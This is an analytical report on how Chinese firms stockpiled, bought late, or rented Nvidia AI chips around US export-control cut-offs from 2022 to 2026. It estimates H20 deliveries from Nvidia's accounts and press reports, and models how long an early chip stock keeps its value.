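In November 2023, executives had to explain to shareholders how the new rule would affect their companies. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, was the most confident. He told analysts that Tencent had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China and had been "the first to put in order for H800". According to TMTPost's *Tencent Says It Has Enough Chips to Develop AI Model*, he added that Tencent had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan AI model for "at least a couple more generations".

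A week later Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the company had a substantial reserve of chips, enough to keep improving its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for one or two years. He expected the reserve and other alternatives to be enough for serving users too, because inference needs less powerful chips (Fan, 2023, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*).

Both men were speaking to investors, whom they had reason to reassure, and neither gave a number of chips. A "generation" of a model also has no fixed size. If each new Hunyuan needed twice the computing power of the last, the next two would together need six times as much as the current one (2 + 4). If each needed ten times as much, they would need 110 times as much (10 + 100). The same stock of chips could therefore be ample or far too small, depending on how ambitious Tencent chose to be.

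The statements are still some evidence, because a listed company takes a risk if it tells investors something plainly false. The chips almost certainly existed. Both executives also acknowledged problems that weakened their case. According to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023), Lau conceded that the rule would eventually affect Tencent's cloud services, and that the company would have to use its stock more efficiently and look for Chinese-made chips. Li warned that difficulty getting the most advanced chips would hold back AI in China in the long run, and Yicai Global's *Baidu Is Looking for AI Chip Alternatives* reported that Baidu was already seeking replacements.

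Lau's remark is weaker evidence of a deliberate stockpile. Toh's CNN story, *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*, describes Tencent as rushing to build up its inventory before the restrictions, but notes that Lau did not specify when it bought the chips. Tencent was already renting out H800s in April 2023, a month before Nvidia's public warning, so some of its stock must have come from ordering a new product promptly, which a large cloud company would do anyway.

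Lau gave a similar answer two years later, in November 2025, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. He told analysts that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use but was putting internal needs ahead of renting chips to others, and that its cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage. Lau's 2023 forecast had held up on both points, but that doesn't prove that the H800s lasted two generations, because Tencent had been able to buy H20s in the meantime.

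### Wealth, access and a date nobody could choose

For the 2022 cut-off, later supply is clearly the better explanation: few firms had many A100s, and replacements came within months.

The evidence from 2023 is more mixed. Timing decided how much equipment entered China, and a firm that had H800s in October owned chips that others could no longer order. But all the big purchases with an identifiable buyer were made by rich companies that were already established Nvidia customers. The early-buying explanation depends on cases in which a firm gained because it bought sooner than a competitor with similar means, and the closest example is Tencent's claim to have been first in line for the H800.

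ByteDance's almost 70,000 undelivered A800s, equal to about 22,000 H100s, are the largest loss that can be traced to a single company. ByteDance still outspent Tencent in 2024 and, by Caijing's account, sold Tencent chips from its own stockpile. It should have fallen behind Tencent if the chips that Chinese firms held in October 2023 had fixed their order. ByteDance's wealth let it recover from missing the A800s, although it did not get them delivered on time.

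## How much of the 2025 H20 rush was delivered

Chinese firms had more time to prepare for the third cut-off, on the H20, than for either of the first two, because after two bans they could guess that another might follow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024, according to Nikkei Asia. They asked Nvidia to ship about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May 2025. Deliveries stopped on April 9, when the licence requirement took effect.

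Nvidia's accounts suggest that about 30% of Chinese customers' H20 orders arrived in time. This figure is an inference, because the accounts don't list every H20 order.

### The size of the orders

Press reports, all citing anonymous sources, put the orders at $12 billion to $18 billion. Nikkei Asia reported more than $12 billion in rush orders from the three firms. The Information reported at least $16 billion in orders in the first three months of 2025 from a group of Chinese companies, including those three. A mid-April Reuters story, carried by The Financial Express as *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025), reported $18 billion in orders since the start of the year.

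All three figures could be right, since the larger ones seem to cover more buyers or a longer period. The implied prices are also similar. One million chips for $12 billion is $12,000 each, and $16 billion divided by the 1.3 million H20s that the Institute for Progress counted as on order is about $12,300 each.

None of these figures is a count of deliveries, though some coverage has treated them as such. Data Center Dynamics described the $16 billion as total H20 exports for the first three months of the year. The Information had reported only orders, and had warned that they would be a windfall for Nvidia only if it could deliver the chips before any new restrictions.

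### Stockpiling and the demand for DeepSeek

The orders surged in the same weeks as DeepSeek's popularity, so fear of a ban cannot explain all of them. DeepSeek had released R1 freely, so other companies could run it on their own servers. Tencent began building DeepSeek's models into WeChat, its messaging app, in February. R1 also works through a problem at length before it answers. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Jensen Huang said that such reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times more tokens per task. Huang has an interest in a high figure because Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, but even a much smaller increase would have left Chinese firms short of capacity for inference, which the H20 does well.

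People in the industry disagreed about whether demand for DeepSeek's models or stockpiling drove more of the purchases. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, cites a February Reuters report whose sources attributed the boom mainly to DeepSeek rather than fear of regulation. Smaller firms in health care and education were also buying servers to run DeepSeek's models, and these firms were unlikely to be stockpiling. After the ban, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that "every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance". Executives had some reason to sound well prepared by then, but Nikkei Asia's other sources date the preparations to 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 existed.

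The delivery date the three firms requested is better evidence of stockpiling than the size of their order. Demand for DeepSeek explains why they wanted more chips than the year before, but it explains less well why they wanted a full year's supply by May, since chips earn nothing until a data centre has room for them.

Scarcity gave buyers another reason to hurry. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* describes a March 2025 notice in which H3C, one of China's largest server makers, told clients that its H20 stock was nearly gone and that it expected new shipments by mid-April. H3C would give priority to stable, long-term customers whose orders earned it higher margins. H3C later denied issuing the notice, but a distributor gave Reuters a similar account, saying that sellers had promised him chips and then sold them to others at higher prices.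 If this was common, the chips that arrived went mostly to firms with money and established suppliers, regardless of when they ordered.

### What Nvidia had sold by April 9

Besides the $4.6 billion of H20s that it had sold before April 9 and the $2.5 billion that it could not ship in the quarter ending April 27, Nvidia (2025) expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter. Together these make up the business that Nvidia would have done with the H20 over six months:

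4.6 + 2.5 + 8.0 = $15.1 billion

The delivered share is 4.6 ÷ 15.1, or 30%. The total is close to the orders reported in the press, which suggests that the press and Nvidia were describing roughly the same orders. Nikkei Asia's source said that several billion dollars' worth of chips had arrived, which is also consistent with these figures. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the following quarter, so the missing chips were not delivered then either.

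The estimate has several weak points, and they don't all push it the same way:

- Some of the $4.6 billion probably paid for chips that customers had ordered in 2024. If so, less than 30% of the 2025 orders arrived.
- The press figures start on January 1, but Nvidia's quarter began on January 27. Any rush orders that Nvidia filled in the first weeks of January are missing from the $4.6 billion, so the true share could be somewhat higher.
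- The $8 billion was a forecast. Kress, the chief financial officer, described it on the earnings call as orders planned for the quarter, and later as "a possibility".
- Kress also said that Nvidia had further orders, due after July, that it would not be able to fill. Counting those lowers the share.

Huang gave a clue to the size of these later orders nine days before the results. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025) that Nvidia had "walked away from $15 billion of sales". His figure covers only lost sales, whereas the $15.1 billion above includes the $4.6 billion Nvidia did sell. If he was right, the later orders came to about $4.5 billion (15 − 2.5 − 8), and the whole order book to $19.6 billion.

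| Measure of the orders | Amount | Share covered by $4.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rush orders of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (Nikkei Asia) | over $12 billion | at most 38% |
| Sales made or expected, late January to late July (Nvidia) | about $15.1 billion | 30% |
| Orders by Chinese firms, January to March (The Information) | at least $16 billion | at most 29% |
| All H20 orders since the start of 2025 (The Financial Express) | $18 billion | 26% |
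| Sales made plus all lost sales (Stratechery) | about $19.6 billion | 23% |

The first row is generous, because it treats every H20 that Nvidia sold that quarter as if it had gone to the three firms.

Nvidia had already shipped 65% of the $7.1 billion in orders due by April 27, so a low share of total orders delivered doesn't mean it was failing to keep up. Many of the other orders were for later in the year. The Financial Express reports that major Chinese cloud companies were still expecting H20s by year-end when news of the ban broke. Nvidia had known for about a week and had not told at least some of them. Yet an executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that both companies had expected the ban and were calm about it. Both reports could be true if the firms expected a ban but were wrong about when it would come.

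The date of the letter greatly affected how many H20s were delivered. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them over 72 days, or about $64 million a day. If the unshipped $2.5 billion was all due in the 19 days left in the quarter, shipments would have roughly doubled to $132 million a day. That fits H3C's notice that new supplies were due by mid-April. A letter sent on April 28 would have let Nvidia deliver over 50% more.

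But even without the ban, the three firms probably would not have received their million chips by the end of May. If Nvidia had spread the next quarter's $8 billion in H20 sales evenly over the quarter, its total H20 sales since late January would not have passed $12 billion until the second half of June, and some of those chips would have gone to other customers.

### From dollars to chips

At $12,000 each, $4.6 billion buys about 383,000 H20s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a 2025 price of $10,000 to $13,000, which gives a range of 354,000 to 460,000. Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* summarises a report by The Information that many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with the faster memory of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The upgraded chip presumably cost more, so the number may be nearer the low end.

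At 0.15 of an H100 each, 383,000 H20s equal about 57,000 H100-equivalents. The $10.5 billion of chips that Nvidia had not delivered by late July come to 875,000 H20s, or about 131,000 H100-equivalents.

As a rough check, Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in inventory in July 2025, according to the Reuters sources in Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). This is fewer than 875,000, as one would expect if Nvidia had not yet made all the chips for the second quarter when the ban came. Kress said that Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-down covered purchase commitments to suppliers as well as finished stock.

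Published comparisons of the H20 and H100 for inference differ widely. Nikkei Asia puts the H20 at 20% of the H100's inference capability. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, found the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The first figure is close to the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds, and the second is plausible if memory limits speed. By the second figure, the 383,000 H20s could do the inference work of about 460,000 H100s, eight times what the standard conversion implies.

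The rush therefore helped the buyers serve users far more than it helped them train models. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still relied for training on H100s and H800s bought earlier. He thought Chinese chips or cloud services could partly replace the H20 for small and medium-sized models, but a shortage of H20s could severely limit the use of large ones.

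### ByteDance's 100 billion yuan

Caijing reported in April 2025 that ByteDance had a stock of chips worth 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion), by far the largest attributed to one firm. ByteDance called the report untrue. The South China Morning Post's headline summary describes the chips as all H20s, but the article itself says only "chips".

ByteDance's $13.7 billion of chips can hardly have been H20s alone. That amount is about 80% of Nvidia's entire revenue from China in the year to January 26, 2025, which was about $17 billion. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch and the ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If ByteDance had bought $13.7 billion of these, only about $4 billion worth would have been left for all other Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba. The figure also exceeds ByteDance's estimated capital spending for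 all of 2024, which was 80 billion yuan.

The 100 billion yuan figure for ByteDance's stock of Nvidia chips is easier to believe if the stock is defined broadly. ByteDance had been buying Nvidia chips for years, so the figure could include A100s, A800s and H800s. It may also include servers and networking equipment, or chips in ByteDance's data centres in Southeast Asia and Europe, which Nvidia may not have counted in its China revenue. Caijing's sources may also have counted orders that Nvidia never filled, or valued the chips at what they would fetch after the ban. ByteDance probably has a large stock, since two of Nikkei Asia's sources said it was among the most aggressive buyers of Nvidia chips, but the 100 billion yuan figure is not evidence that its H20 orders arrived.

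### The million H20s of 2024

Chinese firms got far more H20s in 2024, when the chip was freely available, than in the weeks of the rush. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia sold about one million that year, according to Business Day, and TrendForce (2025) gives the same number. Reuters cites analysts who put the revenue at more than $12 billion. The estimate is open to doubt, since heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* notes that it is well above earlier reports.

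By revenue, the three months of the rush supplied only about a quarter of the H20s that China legally imported before the ban. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 accounted for about 13% of the $102.3 billion that Nvidia earned from AI computing hardware and related services in the year to January 2025. That is $13.3 billion, or 1.1 million chips at $12,000 each. Adding the $4.6 billion from the next quarter gives $17.9 billion, which is probably how Epoch AI arrived at its total of almost $18 billion.

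Even that overstates what the rush added, because Chinese firms would have bought some H20s in early 2025 anyway. Nvidia began shipping the chip in February 2024, so its $12 billion in sales that year averaged about $1.1 billion a month. At that rate, it would have sold $2.6 billion between January 27 and April 9. The surge in orders added about $2 billion to this, or 170,000 chips, equivalent to 25,000 H100s. The increase was smaller still if H20 sales were already growing in late 2024. Part of it also came from DeepSeek's popularity.

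The million chips from 2024, by contrast, amount to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Some of them may also have been stockpiled, since the three big firms began preparing that year, but nobody has published a figure that separates those purchases from ordinary ones. A firm that bought H20s throughout 2024 had received eleven months of deliveries by the end of the year, while one that began buying only after R1 came out had less than three months before the ban, when H20s were already scarce.

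## Which firms arrived late, and why

A few rich companies made most of the known purchases before each cut-off. Other Chinese AI firms arrived late, meaning they tried to buy large numbers of chips only after a cut-off, or too close to it for anyone to supply them. Lack of money explains only some of these cases.

### Founded late or funded late

Moonshot AI and Baichuan, two start-ups that develop language models, were founded in spring 2023, so neither could have bought A100s while those chips were freely on sale. But their founding date can't be the whole reason they arrived late, because both still had about half a year to buy A800s and H800s legally, and 01.AI, a start-up of the same age, did buy early.

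Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, started early but had little cash. It was founded in 2019 and released a model with more than 100 billion weights in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It ended that year with 219 million yuan in cash, or about $32 million. Spending all of it on chips, at the roughly $10,000 that the biggest firms later paid for an A800, would have bought about 3,000, when High-Flyer already owned more than 10,000 A100s.

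Zhipu got much more money in 2023 and finished the year with 1.25 billion yuan in cash. That year its long-term assets, which include computing hardware, grew from 62 million to 997 million yuan. We can't work out a number of GPUs from this total, because it includes other assets and Zhipu has not published which chips it bought or leased. Still, the increase suggests Zhipu began acquiring hardware as soon as it could pay for it. By the end of 2024 it had 2.27 billion yuan, but the A800 and H800 had been off the market for more than a year.

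MiniMax, another developer of AI models, had the same problem. It spent $10.6 million on all its research and development in 2022, $70 million in 2023 and $189 million in 2024, so its budget was largest after export controls had cut off Nvidia's best chips.

Investors became willing to fund large language models only after ChatGPT showed what they could do, and by then the first cut-off had passed. A start-up asking investors for the money to buy 10,000 A100s in 2021 would have struggled to explain why it needed them, whereas High-Flyer already had a business that used them.

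### What dealers charged in 2023

A start-up that had some money in the summer of 2023 still had to find a seller. The Wall Street Journal reported in late June that Washington might ban unlicensed sales of the A800, perhaps within weeks, and prices in China soon rose. Li (2023) collected dealers' asking prices in *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips*. In early July, one dealer said prices had risen 20% to 30% in about a week because nobody wanted to sell. By late July, dealers were asking several times what Nvidia's big customers paid.

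The last column of the table shows how many chips 500 million yuan would have bought. Zhipu and MiniMax each spent about that much on all their research and development that year.

| Buyer and date | Price per chip (yuan) | Chips for 500 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| The four big firms' order for 2023 delivery, A800 | about 72,000 | 6,900 |
| Large order from a dealer, early July, A800 | over 100,000 | under 5,000 |
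| Small order from a dealer, early July, A800 | at least 110,000 | at most 4,500 |
| Dealers, late July, A800 or H800 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

The late-July prices may not have been as bad as they look, because they mix two chips, and Li's sources don't give separate prices for each. An H800 does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as an A800, so a buyer who paid 300,000 yuan for an H800 got slightly more computing speed per yuan than one who paid 100,000 for an A800. But a buyer who paid 300,000 yuan for an A800 paid three times as much for the same chip.

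Buying in bulk from a dealer saved only about 10% in early July. Being able to buy directly from Nvidia mattered far more. Even major internet companies had to rely on their earlier business with Nvidia to stock up, and an industry insider said that negotiating with Nvidia's China office was different from talking directly to Jensen Huang in the United States. Li also cites a June report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that all the leading internet companies with cloud businesses had already placed large orders, so they ordered before the July price rise.

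Early buying may therefore also have helped in a way that didn't depend on the chips themselves. A company that had bought Nvidia hardware for years, for whatever purpose, was a familiar customer when supplies ran short. The server maker H3C reportedly planned to ration H20s in much the same way in 2025, by favouring long-standing clients. A start-up could raise money within a few months, but building a purchasing history took longer.

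### Firms under sanctions, and chips that Beijing kept out

iFlytek, known for speech recognition, and SenseTime, known for image recognition, had a different problem. Since October 2019 both have been on the Entity List, a US government list of organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled American technology without a licence. Nvidia launched the A100 the following year. The chip cut-offs of 2022 and 2023 therefore told these two firms little about whether they could buy, and no amount of foresight about chip rules would have removed them from the list.

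Both companies still used A100s through AI-Galaxy, a cloud computing company, according to a Financial Times report cited by Gupta and colleagues. The same paper describes other ways around the list, including purchases by subsidiaries that are not on it and by dealers who first acquire the chips through a foreign company. We can therefore assume that a sanctioned firm had trouble buying chips openly, but not that it had few of them.

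The US added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. The company told investors that this had done it no serious harm, because it hadn't relied on anything covered by US export rules since at least 2022. This is surprising for a developer of large AI models. A likely explanation is that Zhipu was mostly buying computing as a service from another company that owned the hardware. In late 2025, MiniMax similarly told investors that it made no significant direct use of American technology, but warned that export controls could stop its suppliers in China from getting the hardware they needed to serve it.

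The Chinese government can also delay a firm's access to chips. Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues, and has urged companies to use Chinese chips. Those H200s equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the combined computing power of the A100s, A800s and H800s in Zakaria's count. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it had received some US licences. Firms hoping for these chips could not have avoided the delay by ordering before 2025, because the US had not yet agreed to allow the sales.

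### Rich firms that could have bought more

If their employees' low counts of suitable chips are right, most of China's internet giants chose not to buy many before August 2022. They had the money and already knew Nvidia, but they saw no reason to own tens of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia's A800 later let them catch up, so the mistake delayed them by months.

Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all joined the rush to buy Nvidia chips in 2023, so it is hard to find a Chinese tech giant that stayed out that year. After that, the firms differed in how much they spent, with ByteDance spending the most.

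Alibaba is the strongest candidate for a rich firm harmed by its caution in buying chips. Zhou Chang left its Qwen team ten months after the H800 cut-off, citing a lack of computing power. But the shortage could also have come from how Alibaba divided its chips among departments, since it has cloud customers to serve as well. Its Qwen models remained among China's best known, so this is at most weak evidence of lasting harm.

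The early-buying explanation needs a rich firm that missed a cut-off and stayed short for years. None of the giants fits that description well.

### Renting from someone who owns chips

Most start-ups ended up renting computing power. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent 1.15 billion yuan of its 1.6 billion yuan research and development budget on computing services, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Its revenue in that period was 191 million yuan, a sixth of that amount. Zhipu spent another 36 million yuan or so on computing services for its customers, so nearly all the rented capacity went into developing models.

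At the price the big firms paid in 2023, 1.15 billion yuan would have bought about 16,000 A800s, or 5,000 H100-equivalents. Zhipu could not have run that many for the same money, because the owner of a chip also needs servers, buildings and electricity. But an owner pays for the chip only once, while Zhipu has to pay rent every half-year. MiniMax also rents computing power, and it attributed the growth in its operating expenses mainly to outside cloud services for training.

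Renting chips let a latecomer build very good models. Moonshot used Nvidia chips in other countries to develop Kimi K3, its leading model of 2026, and The Information considered those chips decisive, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. But in July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscriptions because demand had outrun its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). The company had already warned users about shortages in 2024.

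By November, Moonshot was looking for capacity in several places. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes an attempt to rent from European companies that specialise in hiring out GPUs. US law still permitted such rentals at the time. Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China with Nvidia's B300, a chip banned from sale to the country. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

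Even if the documents are genuine, the deal was small. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the deal probably covered 256 chips. The US rule of November 2026 treats 330 of Nvidia's B200s as roughly equal to 750 H100s. If a B300 counts about the same as a B200, Moonshot was renting the equivalent of about 580 H100s, or 3% of the computing power that Yicai Global attributed to DeepSeek.

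Start-ups that rent chips inside China depend on what the owners can spare. A cloud company with 100,000 chips might use 80,000 itself and rent out the rest. If its own needs grow by 10%, it takes another 8,000 chips, and the number left for customers falls by 40%, from 20,000 to 12,000. In 2025, Tencent put its own needs ahead of its cloud customers'. The company renting out the chips may also sell a chatbot that competes with the start-up's.

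Some firms turned to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers instead, but firms can be late to order from them too. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that Chinese makers would have "a huge gap to fill" if it stopped supplying the country. The wait for the newest Chinese chips is now more than a year, so a firm that ordered from Huawei only after missing Nvidia's chips may have to wait behind companies that ordered sooner.

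### Foresight against money

By the summer of 2023, anyone following the news could expect a ban. Dealers had seen the same news and raised their prices, so a small buyer who expected the ban paid several times as much for the same chip. Anticipating a ban helps buyers most when they do it before dealers do.

The reports suggested a ban in July 2023, but it came in October. A start-up that paid 500,000 yuan for a chip in late July to beat the deadline had almost three more months to look for a better offer, though it could not have known that.

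The new rule on overseas rentals set off a similar rush in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a November 12 Reuters story, based on three unnamed people, that Chinese firms were trying to secure Nvidia chips abroad. One major cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, some companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. The US government announced the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. A firm still discussing the matter when the story appeared had a week to act and little chance of getting chips, whatever its size.

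That deadline affected ByteDance despite its wealth. Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve the company. About a year earlier, MiniMax had told investors that export controls could cut off its suppliers' hardware, but it still had to rent computing power.

Several firms had reasons to buy Nvidia chips even if they did not foresee export controls. High-Flyer could use its A100s for trading, Tencent got its first H800s by ordering the new chip promptly, and some firms bought H20s through 2024 to serve their users.

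On this evidence, money mattered more than foresight. A correct forecast was almost useless to a firm without money and a good relationship with Nvidia, whereas a firm with both could get chips by luck. The four giants of 2023 had the money, the relationship and the forecast, so their case doesn't show how much the forecast added.

Still, when the money arrived made a difference among moderately funded firms, even if they eventually raised similar totals. Zhipu had more than 2 billion yuan at the end of 2024, enough for well over 20,000 A800s at the big firms' 2023 price, but it could no longer buy them legally. A firm with the same sum in the summer of 2023 could at least have tried. Timing mattered less for the largest firms, because they had money before and after every cut-off.

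### The stockpilers nobody hears about

This evidence overstates the case for early buying because it draws on success stories. Journalists and analysts looked into High-Flyer's chip purchases because DeepSeek became famous. They would not have looked as closely at a firm that bought thousands of GPUs and then produced a mediocre model.

Suppose ten smaller firms had each stockpiled Nvidia chips by 2022, and one later built a famous model. The public would know only about that firm, so stockpiling would seem to have worked every time, when the true success rate was one in ten. Even the true rate would not show whether stockpiling helped. If ten out of a hundred firms without a stockpile also built famous models, the chips made no difference to the odds.

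There may be few firms that bought very large stocks of chips without visible results. If CSIS is right that only four technology giants had as many A100s as High-Flyer, no unknown hedge fund had 10,000 of them. But the best-known case for early buying then rests on one firm. Nobody has counted the firms with 500 or 2,000 chips, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

Executives' recollections add to the problem because companies that stocked up before a ban have good reason to tell shareholders afterward, as Tencent did, while the others have reason to avoid the subject.

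The same bias affects what we know about latecomers, in the opposite direction. Moonshot is well known because it built K3 on rented chips, which makes arriving late look survivable. A start-up that closed or gave up on large models because it couldn't find enough GPUs would rarely make the news, and its founders might blame something else. We can't work out either group's success rate without a list of all the firms that tried, including those that failed.

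### Who is most exposed in late 2026

Benjamin Ho of Maybank considers start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable to the new US rule, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. According to Kok and colleagues, Ho expects the release of new models to "slow down significantly", and at least two of Nvidia's server partners have already suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

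Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) gives a slightly different list of laboratories whose progress could slow: Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek's inclusion fits poorly with the early-buying explanation, since it is the most famous early buyer. It doesn't have to rent from a competitor as Moonshot does, but it still needs new chips to grow.

The delays may already have begun. Cornelißen writes that Z.ai had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and now hopes to release it by the end of the year, though the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Moonshot has been releasing its leading models about six months apart. If it lost all access to computing power abroad, that gap could grow to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not appear until the middle of 2027. These dates come from unnamed insiders. Chinese laboratories also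 face an obstacle besides chips, as American companies are making it harder for them to train on the outputs of American models.

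## How long an early stock keeps its value

By late 2026, the chips that Chinese firms bought before the first two cut-offs are between three and six years old. They now make up a smaller share of these firms' stock, mainly because the firms have added many newer chips. Some of the early chips have also failed, but this accounts for far less of the decline.

### A formula for the early stock's share

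The share of a firm's compute that still comes from its early stock is:

share = R ÷ (R + A), where R = S × (1 − d)^t

- S is the early stock on the day of the cut-off, in H100-equivalents.
- d is the fraction of those chips that fail, or that the owner retires, each year.
- t is the number of years since the cut-off.
- R is what remains of the stock after those losses.
- A is all the working compute the firm has added since, whether it owns the chips or rents them.

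A hypothetical firm had 50,000 H800s in October 2023, equal to 50,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, and loses 5% of them a year. It adds 10,000 H100-equivalents a year (about 67,000 H20s) if later supply is slow, or 100,000 H100-equivalents a year if supply is fast. All these inputs are illustrative, and the calculation ignores failures among the newer chips.

| Years after the cut-off | Early stock left | Share with slow supply | Share with fast supply |
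|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47,500 | 83% | 32% |
| 3 | 42,900 | 59% | 13% |
| 5 | 38,700 | 44% | 7% |

The same numbers give the firm's advantage over a competitor that missed the cut-off but has had identical supply since. The early buyer has R + A, while the competitor has only A. After three years, the early buyer has 2.4 times as much compute if supply has been slow, and 1.14 times as much if it has been fast. Better engineering could easily outweigh the smaller advantage.

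### Wear and retirement

The 5% annual loss rate is a guess, but it matters much less than later supply. Doubling it to 10% lowers the three-year shares only from 59% to 55% and from 13% to 11%. Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk makes no deduction for chips that have burned out. At a loss of 5% a year since October 2023, his 217,000 H100-equivalents of A100s, A800s and H800s would have fallen to about 186,000.

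Early buyers have one advantage over firms with smuggled chips. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it's unclear how well other engineers could repair them. A firm that bought its H800s legally doesn't have to hide them from Nvidia, although Nvidia would still need a licence to send it a replacement H800.

Owners usually retire a working chip when a newer one would make better use of the same electricity and space. A Chinese firm that can't get the newer chip has no reason to switch off the old one, so d tends to be low when A is low.

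### Newer chips

Newer chips make old ones less valuable for training much faster than for inference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth takes about 3.3 years to double. Release prices double about every 5 years and power consumption about every 15. Projected over four years, these trends give a new chip:

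- 7 times the arithmetic speed of the old one, or about 4 times as much per dollar and 5.8 times as much per watt;
- 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, or about 1.3 times as much per dollar.

The comparison per watt matters more to a firm that already owns the old chips, because it has already paid for them. Pilz and colleagues measured slower progress for whole AI supercomputers, whose performance per watt improved 1.34 times a year, or 3.2 times over four years. At either rate, a firm with limited electricity and access to new chips gives up a lot of training capacity by running old ones.

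A firm that bought Nvidia H800s in 2023 still had faster chips, at least for arithmetic, than any a latecomer could buy from a Chinese maker at the end of 2025. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nvidia's H200 had about 32% more processing power than the best Chinese chip of the time, Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H800 matches the H200 in arithmetic speed.

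The A800 has aged much worse. Its rated speed is 0.32 of an H100's, which is roughly equal to that of Huawei's older 910B and less than half that of the 910C.

The H800's lead over Chinese chips may now be ending too. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's newer 950PR between the H100 and the H200, though it also reports that the 950PR has less compute than the H200, and therefore less than the H100, which has the same compute. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, reports that Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a chip designed for training, by three quarters to early 2027.

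### Bigger models and better software

The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a firm's stock of chips that could complete one of the largest runs in 30 days in October 2023 would need 120 to 150 days to complete one a year later. After two years, it would need 480 to 750 days, which is too long to be practical.

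This seems to conflict with IFP's finding that AI companies have used recent generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years. But American companies kept buying more chips of the same generation and connecting them into larger clusters. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A Chinese firm with H800s had chips of the same generation but could not legally buy more H800s.

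The four years also run from a chip's release, not its delivery. By that measure, an H800 delivered in October 2023 had about three years left in leading training runs, because it is essentially an H100 from 2022, while an A800 delivered the same day had about one. IFP expects these periods to get shorter, since Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

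Software has helped old chips keep up in inference. One method is to store each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. A model with 70 billion weights then takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 140, so the chip reads a quarter as much for each token. In the simple one-user calculation, this raises an H800 server chip's speed from about 24 tokens a second to at most 96. Hopper chips can't calculate in 4 bits, but IFP explains that they can store the weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, with much of the same benefit.

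Such gains don't raise the early stock's share in the formula, because newer chips can run the same software. They may lower the stock's relative value. When both chips train with 8-bit numbers, the H200 does 70% as much work per dollar as Nvidia's newer B300. IFP estimates the H200 would do only 20% as much work per dollar if developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which the B300 handles directly.

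Even so, an early stock can serve far more users than it could when the firm bought it. A firm with too few H800s to train its next big model can still use them to run its current one.

### What entered China after April 2025

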